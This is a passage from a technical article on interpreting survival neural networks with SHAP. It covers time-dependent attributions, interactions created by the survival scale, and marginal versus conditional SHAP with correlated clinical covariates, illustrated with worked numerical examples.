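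For three other covariates, they describe nearly straight rising curves with red and blue well separated, and read this as a clear and consistent effect on the prediction. If the colours were separated from left to right, that would show only that the two covariates are correlated, as days on a ventilator and days in intensive care are likely to be.

The network was also very flexible given how few deaths there were. It started from 76 inputs, kept about 34 of them on average, and classified every training patient correctly. Validation loss was about 0.15, compared with 0.002 in training. The network may therefore have learned interactions that exist only in the training patients, and SHAP would show them as readily as real ones.

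Censoring probably distorted the results less in this study. The researchers excluded 11 patients whom the hospital lost track of during the first year, and reported that no censoring occurred before one year, which is true only of the patients they kept. If those 11 were included, one-year mortality would be between 24% and 28%, depending on how many of them died, compared with 25% in the data they used.

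When the covariates are measured probably matters more. The length of a stay in intensive care is known only when the stay ends, and a patient who dies there on day 3 has a stay of three days. The covariate therefore partly reflects the outcome, which could explain some of the bend in the plot without any interaction.

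## What changes when SHAP explains a survival curve?

A survival function has a value at every time, so each covariate has a curve of SHAP values, and the analyst has to pick a time or average over time before drawing a dependence plot. Turning a log-risk into a survival probability also creates interactions and time trends that the log-risk does not contain, and on the plot these look just like patterns the network learned.

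### One SHAP value for each time

SurvSHAP(t), the method of Krzyziński and colleagues, applies the Shapley formula separately at each time. v(S) becomes the average predicted probability of being event-free at time t when only the covariates in S are known. Positive SHAP values therefore mean higher predicted survival.

With DeepSurv or DeepHit, explaining fifty time points instead of one takes few extra network runs. A single run gives enough to work out a patient's whole curve, so each hybrid record goes through the network once. The regression weights depend only on coalition size, so one regression can cover all the time points, with a column of outcomes for each. Cox-Time is slower because it takes time as an input and needs a separate run for each event time.

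A dependence plot for five-year survival shows each patient's SHAP value at t = 5 years against the covariate, as usual. A value of −0.10 means that SHAP attributes a 10-percentage-point reduction in that patient's predicted five-year survival to the covariate.

### An interaction that comes from the scale

Suppose a network has two independent yes-or-no covariates, diabetes and smoking, each present in half of the patients. Diabetes doubles the predicted hazard and smoking triples it, with no interaction in the log-risk. The survival function is exp(−H₀ × r), where H₀ is the cumulative baseline hazard and r, the relative hazard, is 1, 2, 3 or 6.

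| Patient | r | Survival when H₀ = 0.2 | Survival when H₀ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 81.9% | 13.5% |
| Diabetes only | 2 | 67.0% | 1.8% |
| Smoking only | 3 | 54.9% | 0.2% |
| Both | 6 | 30.1% | below 0.001% |

On the log-risk scale, diabetes has a SHAP value of +0.347 (half of ln 2) for everyone who has it and −0.347 for everyone else, so the dependence plot has one dot in each column and no vertical spread.

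On the survival scale at H₀ = 0.2, the average prediction is 58.5% and the average for patients with diabetes is 48.6%, so diabetes lowers the prediction by 9.9 points if it becomes known first. If smoking status becomes known first, the loss depends on the patient. Non-smokers average 74.5%, and a non-smoker with diabetes has 67.0%, a loss of 7.4 points before rounding. Smokers average 42.5%, and a smoker with diabetes has 30.1%, a loss of 12.4 points. Averaging the two orders gives diabetes a SHAP value of −0.087 for the non-smoker and −0.111 for the smoker.

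| SHAP value of diabetes for a patient who has it | Log-risk | Survival, H₀ = 0.2 | Survival, H₀ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | +0.347 | −0.087 | −0.044 |
| Smoker | +0.347 | −0.111 | −0.016 |

Among patients with diabetes, the red dots (smokers) are below the blue dots (nonsmokers) at the earlier time and above them at the later time. The hazard ratio for diabetes is 2 in both groups throughout, but a reader who saw only the early plot would conclude that diabetes is worse for smokers, and one who saw only the late plot would conclude that it matters less for them.

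The reversal happens because survival cannot fall below zero. While most patients are still event-free, survival is close to 1 minus the cumulative hazard, and doubling a smoker's hazard adds more hazard than doubling a non-smoker's. Later, nearly all the smokers have had the event, so diabetes can barely lower their survival further. In between, when H₀ is about 0.38 and baseline survival is 68%, both groups have a SHAP value of −0.108 and the spread disappears.

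In the survival plot, SHAP also splits each interaction equally between the features involved, so the gap between dots can differ from the change in the prediction. At H₀ = 2.0, the dots for smokers with and without diabetes are 3.1 points apart, but switching the diabetes input for a smoker changes the prediction by only about 0.2 points.

### Averaging over time

ModelOriented's *Global explanations with SurvSHAP(t)*, a guide to the survex package, shows a ready-made dependence plot called a profile. The plot has the covariate's value on the horizontal axis and each patient's SurvSHAP(t) value, averaged over time, on the vertical axis. This avoids having to choose a time, but averaging can hide how the SurvSHAP(t) values change over time. In the diabetes example, averaging the two times gives −0.065 for non-smokers and −0.063 for smokers, so the opposite colour patterns cancel almost exactly.

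If a covariate helps early and harms later, its SHAP values can average to zero over time. Krzyziński and colleagues avoid this in their importance ranking by averaging absolute values, which keeps the size of the effect but loses its direction. Neither average can replace plots at two or three separate times.

The profile's default colours are also uninformative because they aren't chosen to show interactions, so the analyst has to name the second covariate. According to survex's *plot.aggregated_surv_shap* page, the plot is coloured by the plotted covariate itself, while a warning printed in ModelOriented's guide refers to the first covariate in the results. The package can also draw every patient's full SurvSHAP(t) curve, coloured by the covariate's value, which shows whether averaging hides a change of direction.

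A SHAP value can change sign over time even when the network has not learned a time-varying effect. For the network that uses only age, with log-risk 0.5A, the survival plot crosses zero near A = 0.25 early in follow-up. By the time the cumulative baseline hazard reaches 2, low-risk patients account for most of the remaining survival, and the crossing has moved to about A = −0.20. So a patient of average age has a positive SHAP value early in follow-up and a negative one later, although the hazard ratio for age never changes.

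This probably explains a small anomaly in the original SurvSHAP(t) experiments. Krzyziński and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients with one time-varying covariate. For each covariate, they counted the patients whose SHAP values were above zero for more than 5% of the period and below zero for more than 5%. They expected no such patients for a Cox model. They found none for either yes-or-no covariate, but about 7% for two normally distributed ones.

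For a random survival forest, a model that averages many survival trees, the measure identified the time-varying covariate in 95% of patients. In 48% of patients, it also flagged a covariate that was almost pure noise, because SHAP values close to zero easily change sign. A sign change is therefore worth reporting only if the values before and after it are reasonably far from zero.

Growth in a SHAP value over time is just as easy to misread. All predicted survival curves start at 100%, so every SHAP value starts at zero and moves away from it as the curves separate, even under a constant hazard ratio. In one heart failure patient, the SHAP value of ejection fraction (the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat) became more negative during follow-up. The researchers inferred that its importance was increasing, but the change in SHAP value alone doesn't show this.

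Krzyziński and colleagues also plot normalised values, dividing each covariate's SHAP value by the sum of the absolute SHAP values of all covariates. The normalised values still change with H₀ when the hazard ratios are constant. For the non-smoker with diabetes, the normalised share of diabetes rises from 33% at H₀ = 0.2 to 65% at H₀ = 2.0.

### A covariate whose effect really changes

In their 2025 paper on gradient-based explanations, Langbein and colleagues used simulated data to test whether explanations can show a real change. Their method, GradSHAP(t), applies GradientSHAP to the predicted survival probability at each time.

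The simulation had 10,000 patients, 9,500 for training and 500 for testing, followed up to t = 7. The covariate of interest, x₁, ranged from 0 to 1, and the log-hazard contained the term (−3 + 6 ln t)x₁. Of the other covariates, one raised the hazard, one lowered it and one had no effect. The paper's formula, survival curves and results all show that high values of x₁ protect at first and harm later. This is the reverse of its description of the set-up, where x₁ is harmful before t = 2 and protective afterwards.

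The formula gives the right answer for a dependence plot on the log-hazard scale:

φ₁ = (−3 + 6 ln t)(x₁ − 0.5)

The points form a straight line with a slope of −3 at t = 1, 0 at t = 1.65 and 3.6 at t = 3. The slope of the survival plot changes sign later, because survival at t depends on all the hazard up to t. The survival curves of two patients who differ only in x₁, at 0.25 and 0.75, cross at about t = 2.1. At t = 1.9, a high x₁ raises the hazard but still goes with better survival, so a correct hazard plot would show it as harmful and a correct survival plot would show it as protective.

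Cox-Time and DeepHit captured the reversal, and their explanations showed it. DeepSurv could not capture it because its hazard ratios are constant over time by design. The usual performance measures did not reveal this limitation.

| Network | C-index (higher is better) | Integrated Brier score (lower is better) | Captured the reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSurv | 0.86 | 0.060 | No |
| Cox-Time | 0.85 | 0.058 | Yes |
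| DeepHit | 0.805 | 0.095 | Yes |

An analyst who chose a model by C-index would pick DeepSurv, and its log-risk plot for x₁ would have one slope for the whole follow-up period. The SHAP values would accurately explain that network, but the plot would not show that the true effect of x₁ changes direction over time.

Networks that capture a time-varying effect can still spread it to the wrong covariates. Cox-Time attributed part of the change in x₁ to other covariates, and the random survival forest in the SurvSHAP(t) experiments did the same. A modest time trend in one covariate's plot can therefore come from another covariate's effect.

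Readers can easily misinterpret a result even when they know the formula. In the researchers' formula, a high x₁ lowered the hazard until t = 1.65, yet they partly attributed one test-set patient's early event, at t = 1.4, to a high x₁ of 0.753. The more likely reason is the patient's low value of the protective covariate, which multiplied the hazard by about 16.

### Speed and accuracy

In the accuracy test, Langbein and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 simulated patients and explained the predictions for 100 others. The paper gives the number of covariates as 30 in one place and 20 in another. GradSHAP(t) did about as well as SurvSHAP(t) on the sum check, which is a weak test of the individual shares.

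GradSHAP(t) has a clearer advantage in speed. The researchers timed it and SurvSHAP(t) on DeepSurv, Cox-Time and DeepHit with increasing numbers of covariates, using the same number of processor threads and taking the median of 20 runs. SurvSHAP(t)'s running time rose steeply, while GradSHAP(t) stayed much faster even with 50 points per line.

In a further test with five covariates of known importance, the two methods ranked the covariates almost identically for 300 patients, and the rankings agreed with the simulation. SurvLIME's rankings were much closer to random. Rankings are an easier test than dependence plots, because errors in individual points can cancel out in a ranking but still show on a plot.

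The software defaults can undo some of the benefit. The R package for the method, which Koenen and Langbein document in *Gradient-Based Feature Attribution for Survival Neural Networks*, defaults to 50 points per line but only 10 background draws. The mean of a standardised covariate over ten random patients typically misses the true mean by about 0.3. If the software makes a fresh draw for each patient, this error appears as vertical spread instead of the common tilt that a shared background produces. The method is fast enough to make more draws practical. The package can draw curves, contributions and force plots (stacked bars showing how much each covariate raises or lowers one prediction), but an analyst has to export the values to draw a dependence plot.

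### Which patterns the scale can create

The diabetes example is a special case of SurvFD, a theory that Langbein and colleagues published in February 2026. It splits a prediction at each time into an average, a curve for each covariate and a joint term for each group of covariates, and identifies which of these pieces change over time. The main results assume independent covariates. A separate theorem shows that conditional SHAP can give a time-varying effect to a covariate the model does not use if that covariate is correlated with one the model does use.

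Theorem 3.2 states that the log-hazard decomposition has exactly the same time-varying terms as the model, provided that the log-risk is a sum of single-covariate curves or a sum of products of covariates. So if only age has a time-varying effect in such a model, only the age plot changes over time on the log-hazard scale.

For models with products of covariates, the theorem requires every covariate to have mean zero, a condition the proof treats as harmless. Suppose the log-risk is t × A × B, where A and B are independent, coded 0 or 1, and each present in half of the patients. The model has no separate term for A, but the decomposition gives A the curve 0.5t(A − 0.5), which grows in size with time. If we subtract each covariate's mean, the same model has separate time-varying terms for A and B, so whether the formula includes a time-varying effect of A alone depends on the coding.

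Theorem 3.3 covers more general models with a single time-varying joint term. The time trend can leak down into the plots of the covariates in that term, but it cannot leak up into larger groups that contain it. The paper's example has three standard normal covariates and the log-risk

G = x₁² + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂²t

x₁'s own effect, x₁², is constant over time. But x₂² averages 1, so averaging over x₂ turns the joint term into x₁t. So the decomposition gives x₁ the curve x₁² − 1 + x₁t, which tilts more as time passes. A dependence plot for x₁ that tilts over time on the log-hazard scale is good evidence that something involving x₁ varies with time, but that may be an interaction rather than x₁'s own effect.

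Corollary 3.4 shows that on the hazard and survival scales, a time trend in one effect can spread to both lower-order and higher-order terms. If the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ changes over time, a three-way term with x₃ can appear and also change over time, even if x₃ has a constant effect and no interactions in the log-risk.

Proposition 3.5 is the general version of the diabetes example. Even an ordinary Cox model with independent covariates and no product terms has interactions on the hazard and survival scales. For the hazard, the joint term of covariates i and j is

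h₀(t) × (exp(βᵢxᵢ) − E[exp(βᵢXᵢ)]) × (exp(βⱼxⱼ) − E[exp(βⱼXⱼ)]) × a constant for the other covariates

For a smoker with diabetes, this gives (2 − 1.5) × (3 − 2) = 0.5 times the baseline hazard. In a Cox model, h₀(t) changes the size of the term over time but never its sign, so the order of the colours on a hazard plot stays the same.

The proof for the survival scale is less convincing. It relies on survival being a strictly decreasing function of the cumulative hazard, but strict monotonicity does not guarantee interactions. In a Cox model, the log-hazard is a strictly increasing function of the hazard, yet it has no interactions. In the diabetes example, the interaction in survival vanishes at H₀ = 0.38, so it need not exist at every time. The proposition's practical message still holds, because the interaction is present at all other times after the start.

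### Measuring interactions over time

SurvSHAP-IQ, from the same paper, computes SHAP interaction values for each pair of covariates at each chosen time. The researchers tested four ways to estimate these values when a model has too many covariates for an exact calculation. On data sets with 10 to 16 covariates, the regression-based estimator was the most accurate, but it became unstable when the number of sampled coalitions barely exceeded the number of effects. For example, 64 coalitions were too few for ten covariates, which have 55 individual and pairwise effects.

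The researchers ran simulations with ten log-risk formulas in three standard normal covariates and explained both the true functions and fitted models. For the simplest formula, 0.4x₁ − 0.8x₂ − 0.6x₃, one patient's exact contributions are −0.51, −1.93 and 0.39. SurvSHAP-IQ gave −0.52, −1.90 and 0.38 on the log-hazard scale, with pairwise values near zero. The same formula produced clear interactions on the hazard and survival scales, as expected from Proposition 3.5. When a joint term of x₁ and x₃ varied with time, part of the trend appeared in x₁'s own curve, consistent with Theorem 3.3.

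In the formula with an added product x₁x₃, the paper gives that term a coefficient of 0.2, which would make the joint contribution +0.16 for this patient. The reported contribution is −0.72, which suggests a coefficient of about −0.9. The mismatch is probably a reporting error and does not affect the comparison between scales.

The researchers then applied the method to uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye. They trained a model of 100 boosted decision trees on nine covariates from 150 patients and explained its predictions for 77 others, using all 512 coalitions of the covariates for each patient. The C-index was 0.927 in training and 0.758 in the other 77, so the model had probably learned some patterns that exist only in the training data.

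The main predictors were age, the tumour's largest diameter and its mitotic rate (how fast its cells divide). Separating the interactions from the individual effects reduced the differences between patients with similar covariate values, as expected if interactions caused the vertical spread. A small tumour and a low mitotic rate each raised predicted survival, but their interaction was negative. The researchers suggested that the model treats the two as partly redundant.

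The survival scale could have produced this pattern without any redundancy. Non-smokers without diabetes have an interaction value of −0.025 at H₀ = 0.2, because two favourable characteristics together cannot push survival past 100%. At H₀ = 2.0 the value is +0.029. The boosted models in the simulations predicted a log-risk. If the melanoma model did too, computing SHAP values for that log-risk would show whether the pattern comes from redundancy or from the survival scale.

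The choice of output also matters for networks without a log-risk, such as a DeepHit network for breast cancer trained on tissue images and clinical data from 990 patients. For one patient, the researchers explained both the survival probability and the probability of the event at 4.24 years. As expected, the effects had opposite signs, but the pairs of image regions that interacted also differed between the two outputs.

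### Log-risk or survival probability?

Langbein and colleagues favour the log-hazard for studying structure because it is the only one of the three scales without "transformation-induced artifacts". This is a good reason to use it when asking what the network learned. If the log-risk plot of an accurate explanation has no vertical spread, the network has no interaction involving that covariate. If a covariate's log-hazard plots at two times coincide, they give no evidence that its effect changes over time. Survival plots support neither conclusion, because the scale alone can cause vertical spread and changes over time.

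Clinicians, however, make decisions about probabilities. At H₀ = 0.2, diabetes lowers a smoker's predicted survival by 24.8 percentage points and a non-smoker's by 14.8. If a treatment could remove the extra hazard of diabetes, and the predictions were right, it would save a larger share of diabetic smokers than of diabetic non-smokers. Anyone deciding whom to treat first would be wrong to dismiss that difference as an artifact. The log-risk plot, which gives diabetes +0.347 in both groups, omits both the difference and the baseline risk.

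A claim that two covariates interact in the network, or that an effect changes over time, needs a plot on the log-hazard scale. A claim about how much a covariate matters for survival needs a plot on the survival scale at a stated time, chosen for clinical reasons before looking at the plots. Since the colour pattern can reverse, picking the time with the clearest separation would almost guarantee finding an interaction. Predicted mean survival time avoids choosing a time, but Langbein and colleagues warn in their review of interpretable survival methods that reducing a survival distribution to one number loses a lot of information, and that censoring can make the mean unreliable.

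For DeepHit and other networks that output only survival probabilities, the analyst can apply SHAP to log(−log S(t|x)), the logarithm of the cumulative hazard. Under proportional hazards, this equals the log-risk plus a term that depends only on time, and that term cancels in the SHAP values. In the diabetes example, the SHAP value returns to +0.347 for smokers and non-smokers at every time. If the hazards are not proportional, some mixing of effects can remain. The transformed value is also infinite where the predicted survival is exactly 0 or 1.

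## What do SHAP values mean when covariates are correlated?

The worked examples so far have used independent covariates, for which marginal and conditional SHAP agree. Clinical covariates are rarely independent. Creatinine and eGFR carry almost the same information, tumour size partly determines tumour stage, and a patient's blood pressure this year resembles last year's. When covariates are correlated, the two definitions can give different dependence plots for the same network and patients.

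### An unused covariate with a sloping plot

Marginal SHAP takes the values of the unknown covariates from all patients, and conditional SHAP takes them from patients who share the known values.

Suppose a network's log-risk is g = X₁, where X₁ is a standardised blood test. The data also contain a second standardised test, X₂, which the network does not use. Both are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8. When only X₂ is known, marginal SHAP averages the log-risk over X₁ values from all patients, which gives 0. Conditional SHAP averages it over X₁ values from patients with the same X₂, which gives 0.8X₂.

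| Known covariates | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.8X₂ |
| Both | X₁ | X₁ |

Averaging over the two orders gives the SHAP values:

marginal: φ₁ = X₁ and φ₂ = 0

conditional: φ₁ = X₁ − 0.4X₂ and φ₂ = 0.4X₂

In the marginal plot, every SHAP value for X₂ is zero. The conditional plot is a straight line with a slope of 0.4 and no vertical spread, like the plot of a covariate in an ordinary Cox model. A reader can't tell from the conditional plot that changing X₂ has no effect on the model's predictions.

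The conditional plot for X₁ is misleading in a different way, because a reader could easily report an interaction in a network that has only one term. At X₁ = 2, a patient with X₂ = 1 has a SHAP value of 1.60, and a patient with X₂ = 2.2 has 1.12. Colouring the points by X₂ therefore puts red (high X₂) points below blue (low X₂) ones, and the usual ranking of variables to colour by would choose X₂.

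In the false interaction, points with the same X₂ lie on a line of slope 1, so the lines for different values of X₂ are parallel, whereas a real interaction gives lines with different slopes. With exact marginal SHAP values in a network with two covariates, a real interaction also makes the colours swap sides somewhere along the axis, as they did at the knot of the bow tie. If red stays below blue along the whole axis, conditional SHAP with correlated covariates is the likelier explanation.

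The same effect appears in real data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) used an American health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years, with a linear model of age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, so its marginal SHAP value was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it received some of the attribution and the other features received less. They suggest that an auditor could use this to discover that a model depends on a sensitive characteristic through its proxies, even if the developers left that characteristic out.

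Conditional SHAP values also depend on which covariates the analyst includes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* proves this for an exact duplicate. In the example, a patient with X₁ = X₂ = 2 has conditional SHAP values of 1.20 for X₁ and 0.80 for X₂. If the data set records X₂ twice, in different units, X₁ gets 0.93 and each copy of X₂ gets 0.53. The duplicate adds no information, but it lowers the SHAP value of X₁, the only covariate the network uses, by 0.27 on the log-risk scale.

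### Patients who could not exist

Plots made with KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP or GradientSHAP are marginal plots. A covariate that the network doesn't use gets a SHAP value of zero in these plots, but the values depend on the network's output for patients with unrealistic combinations of covariates.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) gives the conditional formulas for normally distributed covariates. Among patients with X₁ = 2, X₂ has a mean of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. Marginal SHAP combines X₁ = 2 with values of X₂ from all patients, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of these combined records have X₂ below zero, compared with about 0.4% of real patients with X₁ = 2.

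Some hybrid records are impossible, not just rare. A hybrid breast cancer record can combine a 10 mm tumour with a stage reserved for tumours over 50 mm. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a driver's licence held by someone under 16. If an analyst adds the product of two covariates as a third input, that input will not equal the product in almost every hybrid record.

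Training does not control what a network predicts for such records. The partial likelihood compares the scores of real patients, so the loss depends on the network's output g only at covariate values that occur in the training data. Changing the output elsewhere would not affect the loss, or the C-index and Brier score on test patients from the same population. The output there depends on the network's design, the penalty and the random starting weights.

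Rozenfeld's *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values* (2024) works out how this can affect SHAP values. X₁ is normally distributed, and X₂ is 1 if X₁ is positive and 0 otherwise, so half of the combinations of X₁ and X₂ values cannot occur. Suppose the prediction rises by 1 per unit of X₁ below zero and by 2 per unit above it. The formula X₁ + X₁X₂ fits this exactly and continues in straight lines into the impossible regions. A decision tree that splits on X₂ first can fit it just as well, but its predictions stay constant in those regions. With these slopes, Rozenfeld's general results give the following marginal SHAP values.

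| Patient | Prediction (both models) | Formula: φ₁, φ₂ | Tree: φ₁, φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 2 | 1.55, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.70 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = 0 | −1 | −1.45, 0.05 | −0.75, −0.65 |

In the tree's dependence plot for X₂, the two columns of points average −0.60 and +0.60, which looks like a strong effect, but in the formula's plot both columns average zero. A tree that never splits on X₂ would predict equally well, and its SHAP values for X₂ would all be zero. All three models make the same prediction for every possible patient, so we could not choose between the plots by testing the models on real patients.

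A dishonest developer could use the hybrid records KernelSHAP creates to hide a model's bias. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes an attack in which Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the hybrid records, so their SHAP values made them look fair.

### Networks that predict alike but attribute differently

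The plots can also be ambiguous when the two networks differ slightly on real patients. If the correlation between the two blood tests rises to 0.98, the log-risks from a network with g = X₁ and one with g = (X₁ + X₂)/2 have a correlation of 0.995 and typically differ by 0.1, a hazard ratio of about 1.1. The table gives the average slope of each dependence plot.

| Network | Marginal: X₁, X₂ | Conditional: X₁, X₂ |
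|---|---|---|
| g = X₁ | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.52, 0.49 |
| g = (X₁ + X₂)/2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The marginal plots are accurate for each network, but they would lead a reader to opposite conclusions about X₂. Enough data could show which formula is closer to the truth, but a Cox model with only these two covariates would need roughly 400 events before the two formulas were two standard errors apart. The heart attack and lung transplantation studies discussed earlier had 66 and 63 deaths.

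With so few events, the penalty used in training can determine how the model divides weight among correlated covariates. A penalty on squared weights favours splitting the weight evenly, because 0.5² + 0.5² is half of 1². A penalty on absolute weights (the lasso) tends to keep one covariate from a correlated group and drop the rest. Two analysts with the same patients could therefore publish a steep plot and a flat one for the same blood test, even if both computed their SHAP values correctly.

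The conditional plots hardly change between the two networks. This stability is useful for finding out which blood tests go with a high predicted risk, but it is a defect for finding out which test the network uses, because the plots look alike whether it uses one or both.

### Arguments for each definition

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make the main argument for marginal SHAP in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They distinguish a patient's real characteristics from the network's inputs. X₁ and X₂ are correlated in patients, but changing the input for X₁ does not change the input for X₂, and the inputs are the only causes of the output. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore the output averaged over the marginal distribution of the others, which is the marginal value function.

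On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP values by the conditional average, and their approximation is the correct quantity, so better estimates of the conditional average do not improve SHAP. Janzing and colleagues illustrate the problem with two yes-or-no covariates that always match and a model that uses only the first. When both are 1, the prediction is 0.5 above average, and conditional SHAP gives each covariate 0.25, including the one the model ignores. Their argument covers only the network's inputs, not what would happen if a patient's blood value changed.

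Aas and colleagues instead want v(S) to be as close as possible to the model's prediction when only some covariates are known. They use the conditional average because it has the smallest expected squared error. If patients with a high X₂ nearly always have a high X₁, a doctor who knows only that X₂ is high should expect a high predicted risk. The marginal average would give an average risk.

Conditional SHAP needs a distribution of the missing covariates for each coalition. Aas and colleagues tried several estimates:

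- a normal distribution, using the mean and variance formulas above
- a Gaussian copula, which keeps each covariate's own distribution and borrows only the pattern of dependence from the normal
- weighted background data, in which patients count more if they resemble the explained patient on the known covariates
- a mixture, with weighted data for up to three known covariates and one of the other two methods beyond that

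The weighted version connects the two definitions. If the weights hardly fall with distance, every background patient counts almost equally and the method approaches ordinary KernelSHAP. If they fall steeply, only close matches count, and these are few once many covariates are known.

Each group's experiments favoured its own definition. Aas and colleagues used a linear model with three normally distributed covariates and measured error against exact conditional SHAP values. Every alternative beat KernelSHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. Janzing and colleagues also used linear models, but they measured error against the marginal SHAP value, which is each coefficient times the covariate's distance from its mean, and conditional SHAP did worse. These experiments test how well software computes a chosen definition, so they cannot show which definition to choose.

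Rozenfeld's first paper adds a causal objection to conditional SHAP. If X₁ causes X₂, an attribution that respects the causal direction gives X₁ to the first test and 0 to the second. If X₂ causes X₁, it gives them X₁ − 0.8X₂ and 0.8X₂. The conditional SHAP values are halfway between these two attributions. Rozenfeld concludes that the method is unsound because it turns correlation into causation in both directions at once. This is a good reason not to read a conditional plot as showing effects. But 0.8X₂ is also the average of the network's predictions for patients with that X₂, and this interpretation needs no causal assumption.

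Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They describe marginal SHAP as "true to the model" and conditional SHAP as "true to the data", and they tested each in a setting meant to suit it.

In one experiment, researchers used a logistic regression that predicted loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's covariates by marginal and by conditional SHAP value, set up to ten of them to their averages one after another in ranked order, and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable, because setting a covariate to its average in a linear model changes the log-odds by the size of that covariate's marginal SHAP value.

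The test for the data was more informative because the correct answer did not depend on either definition of SHAP. It used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. With a lasso fitted to these data, ranking genes by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP. When an elastic net, whose penalty spreads weight among correlated genes, replaced the lasso, marginal SHAP also spread credit among them. Much of the benefit of conditional SHAP here came from spreading credit among similar genes, which the model can do itself.

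*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* calls the choice between conditional and marginal SHAP values a "catch-22". Conditional values need a model of how all the covariates depend on each other, and marginal values need predictions for records unlike any in training. Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that each definition is meaningful in the right context. That settles which definition to use for a given question, but if a hospital wants to know what its network relies on, the marginal SHAP values it needs are still computed partly from patients who could not exist.

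For tree models, the software may compute values between marginal and conditional SHAP. An early version of TreeSHAP estimates conditional averages from the share of training patients in each leaf, so it accounts for some correlation but assigns zero to any covariate the trees don't use. Aas and colleagues found that its estimates of conditional SHAP values can be very inaccurate. A paper that reports "SHAP values" for XGBoost should therefore name the version as well as the method.

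### Keeping to realistic patients

Several researchers have tried to avoid impossible records while keeping the rest of SHAP. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) use the conditional average, which they estimate by training a second network on records with some inputs hidden. The data manifold is the region of covariate values where real records lie.

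Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that this second network is even harder to train than the one it explains. Two of them had written the case for marginal SHAP with Janzing. Their own proposal, ManifoldShap, starts from the marginal average and discards the unrealistic hybrids:

v(S) = E[ g(x_S, X_rest) | the completed record lies in Z ]

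where Z is the region of realistic records. In practice, a classifier that separates real records from artificial ones can define Z. Changing the network's output outside Z no longer changes the SHAP values, which rules out the attack by Slack and colleagues as long as the classifier is accurate.

The restriction can still give credit to a covariate that the model does not use. In the blood test example with a correlation of 0.8 and g = X₁, let Z contain all pairs that differ by less than 1.2, which covers about 94% of patients. For a patient with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, knowing only X₂ limits X₁ to values between −0.2 and 2.2. The average of X₁ in that range is 0.63, and the unused X₂ receives half of it, 0.31. Conditional SHAP would give X₂ 0.40, so ManifoldShap reduces the credit to the unused covariate in this case but does not remove it.

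Rozenfeld's second paper keeps the records realistic by changing the background data. In French motor insurance, a driver's claims score depends heavily on age, because young drivers haven't had time to earn a good one. Rozenfeld computed each driver's SHAP values using a background of drivers of the same age. The values for the score differed clearly from the standard ones, while those for most other covariates hardly changed. But a same-age background cannot attribute any of the prediction to age, so Rozenfeld had to assume that age determines the score and then attribute the differences between age groups to age.

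### Asymmetric Shapley values

An analyst who knows the causal order of some covariates can also build it into the Shapley formula. Frye, Rowat and Feige proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which give up the symmetry property and average only over orders in which a cause becomes known before its effect. For example, if disease stage D depends on gene G, and the causal direction between age C and the other two is unknown, three of the six orders remain: G-D-C, G-C-D and C-G-D.

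For the patient with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = 1, the log-risk of 2 can now be split in five ways.

| Definition | Share of X₁ (used) | Share of X₂ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Manifold-restricted | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| Conditional | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Asymmetric, X₁ causes X₂ | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Asymmetric, X₂ causes X₁ | 1.20 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the covariate that the network ignores gets 40% of the prediction. That could be a sensible description of the disease if X₂ really causes X₁, but it would misstate which inputs the network uses.

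van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, apply the idea to cancer prognosis. Adding genetic data to a model that already contains tumour stage often improves it very little. They argue that this undervalues genes, which may act on the outcome by advancing the disease.

Their simulation has a gene score, a disease state that partly depends on it, and two confounders. The outcome rises with the gene score directly and with the square of the disease state. The researchers fitted a smooth model and divided its R² among the covariates.

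| Covariate | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene score | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Disease state | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Confounder with a direct effect | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Confounder with no direct effect | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The rows here follow the paper's formulas because its table appears to swap the labels of the two confounders. The gene score's share more than quadruples from the first column to the last, although the model and the data stay the same. Its marginal dependence plot reproduces the straight line in the formula, but the conditional and asymmetric plots are curved because these methods attribute part of the disease state's curve to the gene score. Those two plots therefore don't show the shape of the gene score's effect in the fitted model.

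They also studied relapse-free survival in 845 patients with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had an event. Their best model, a type of random forest, had a C-index of 0.754, which fell only to 0.731 without the genetic data. Conditional Shapley values attributed 0.130 of the C-index gain over guessing (0.5) to the genes, and asymmetric ones attributed 0.173. Tumour stage's share was 0.091 with conditional values and 0.062 with asymmetric ones.

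The asymmetric rule assigns shared credit to whichever covariates the analyst places first, so genes get a higher share largely because the analyst assumes that they drive stage. The data do not test that assumption. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting these values causally without further assumptions.

### Correlation and time

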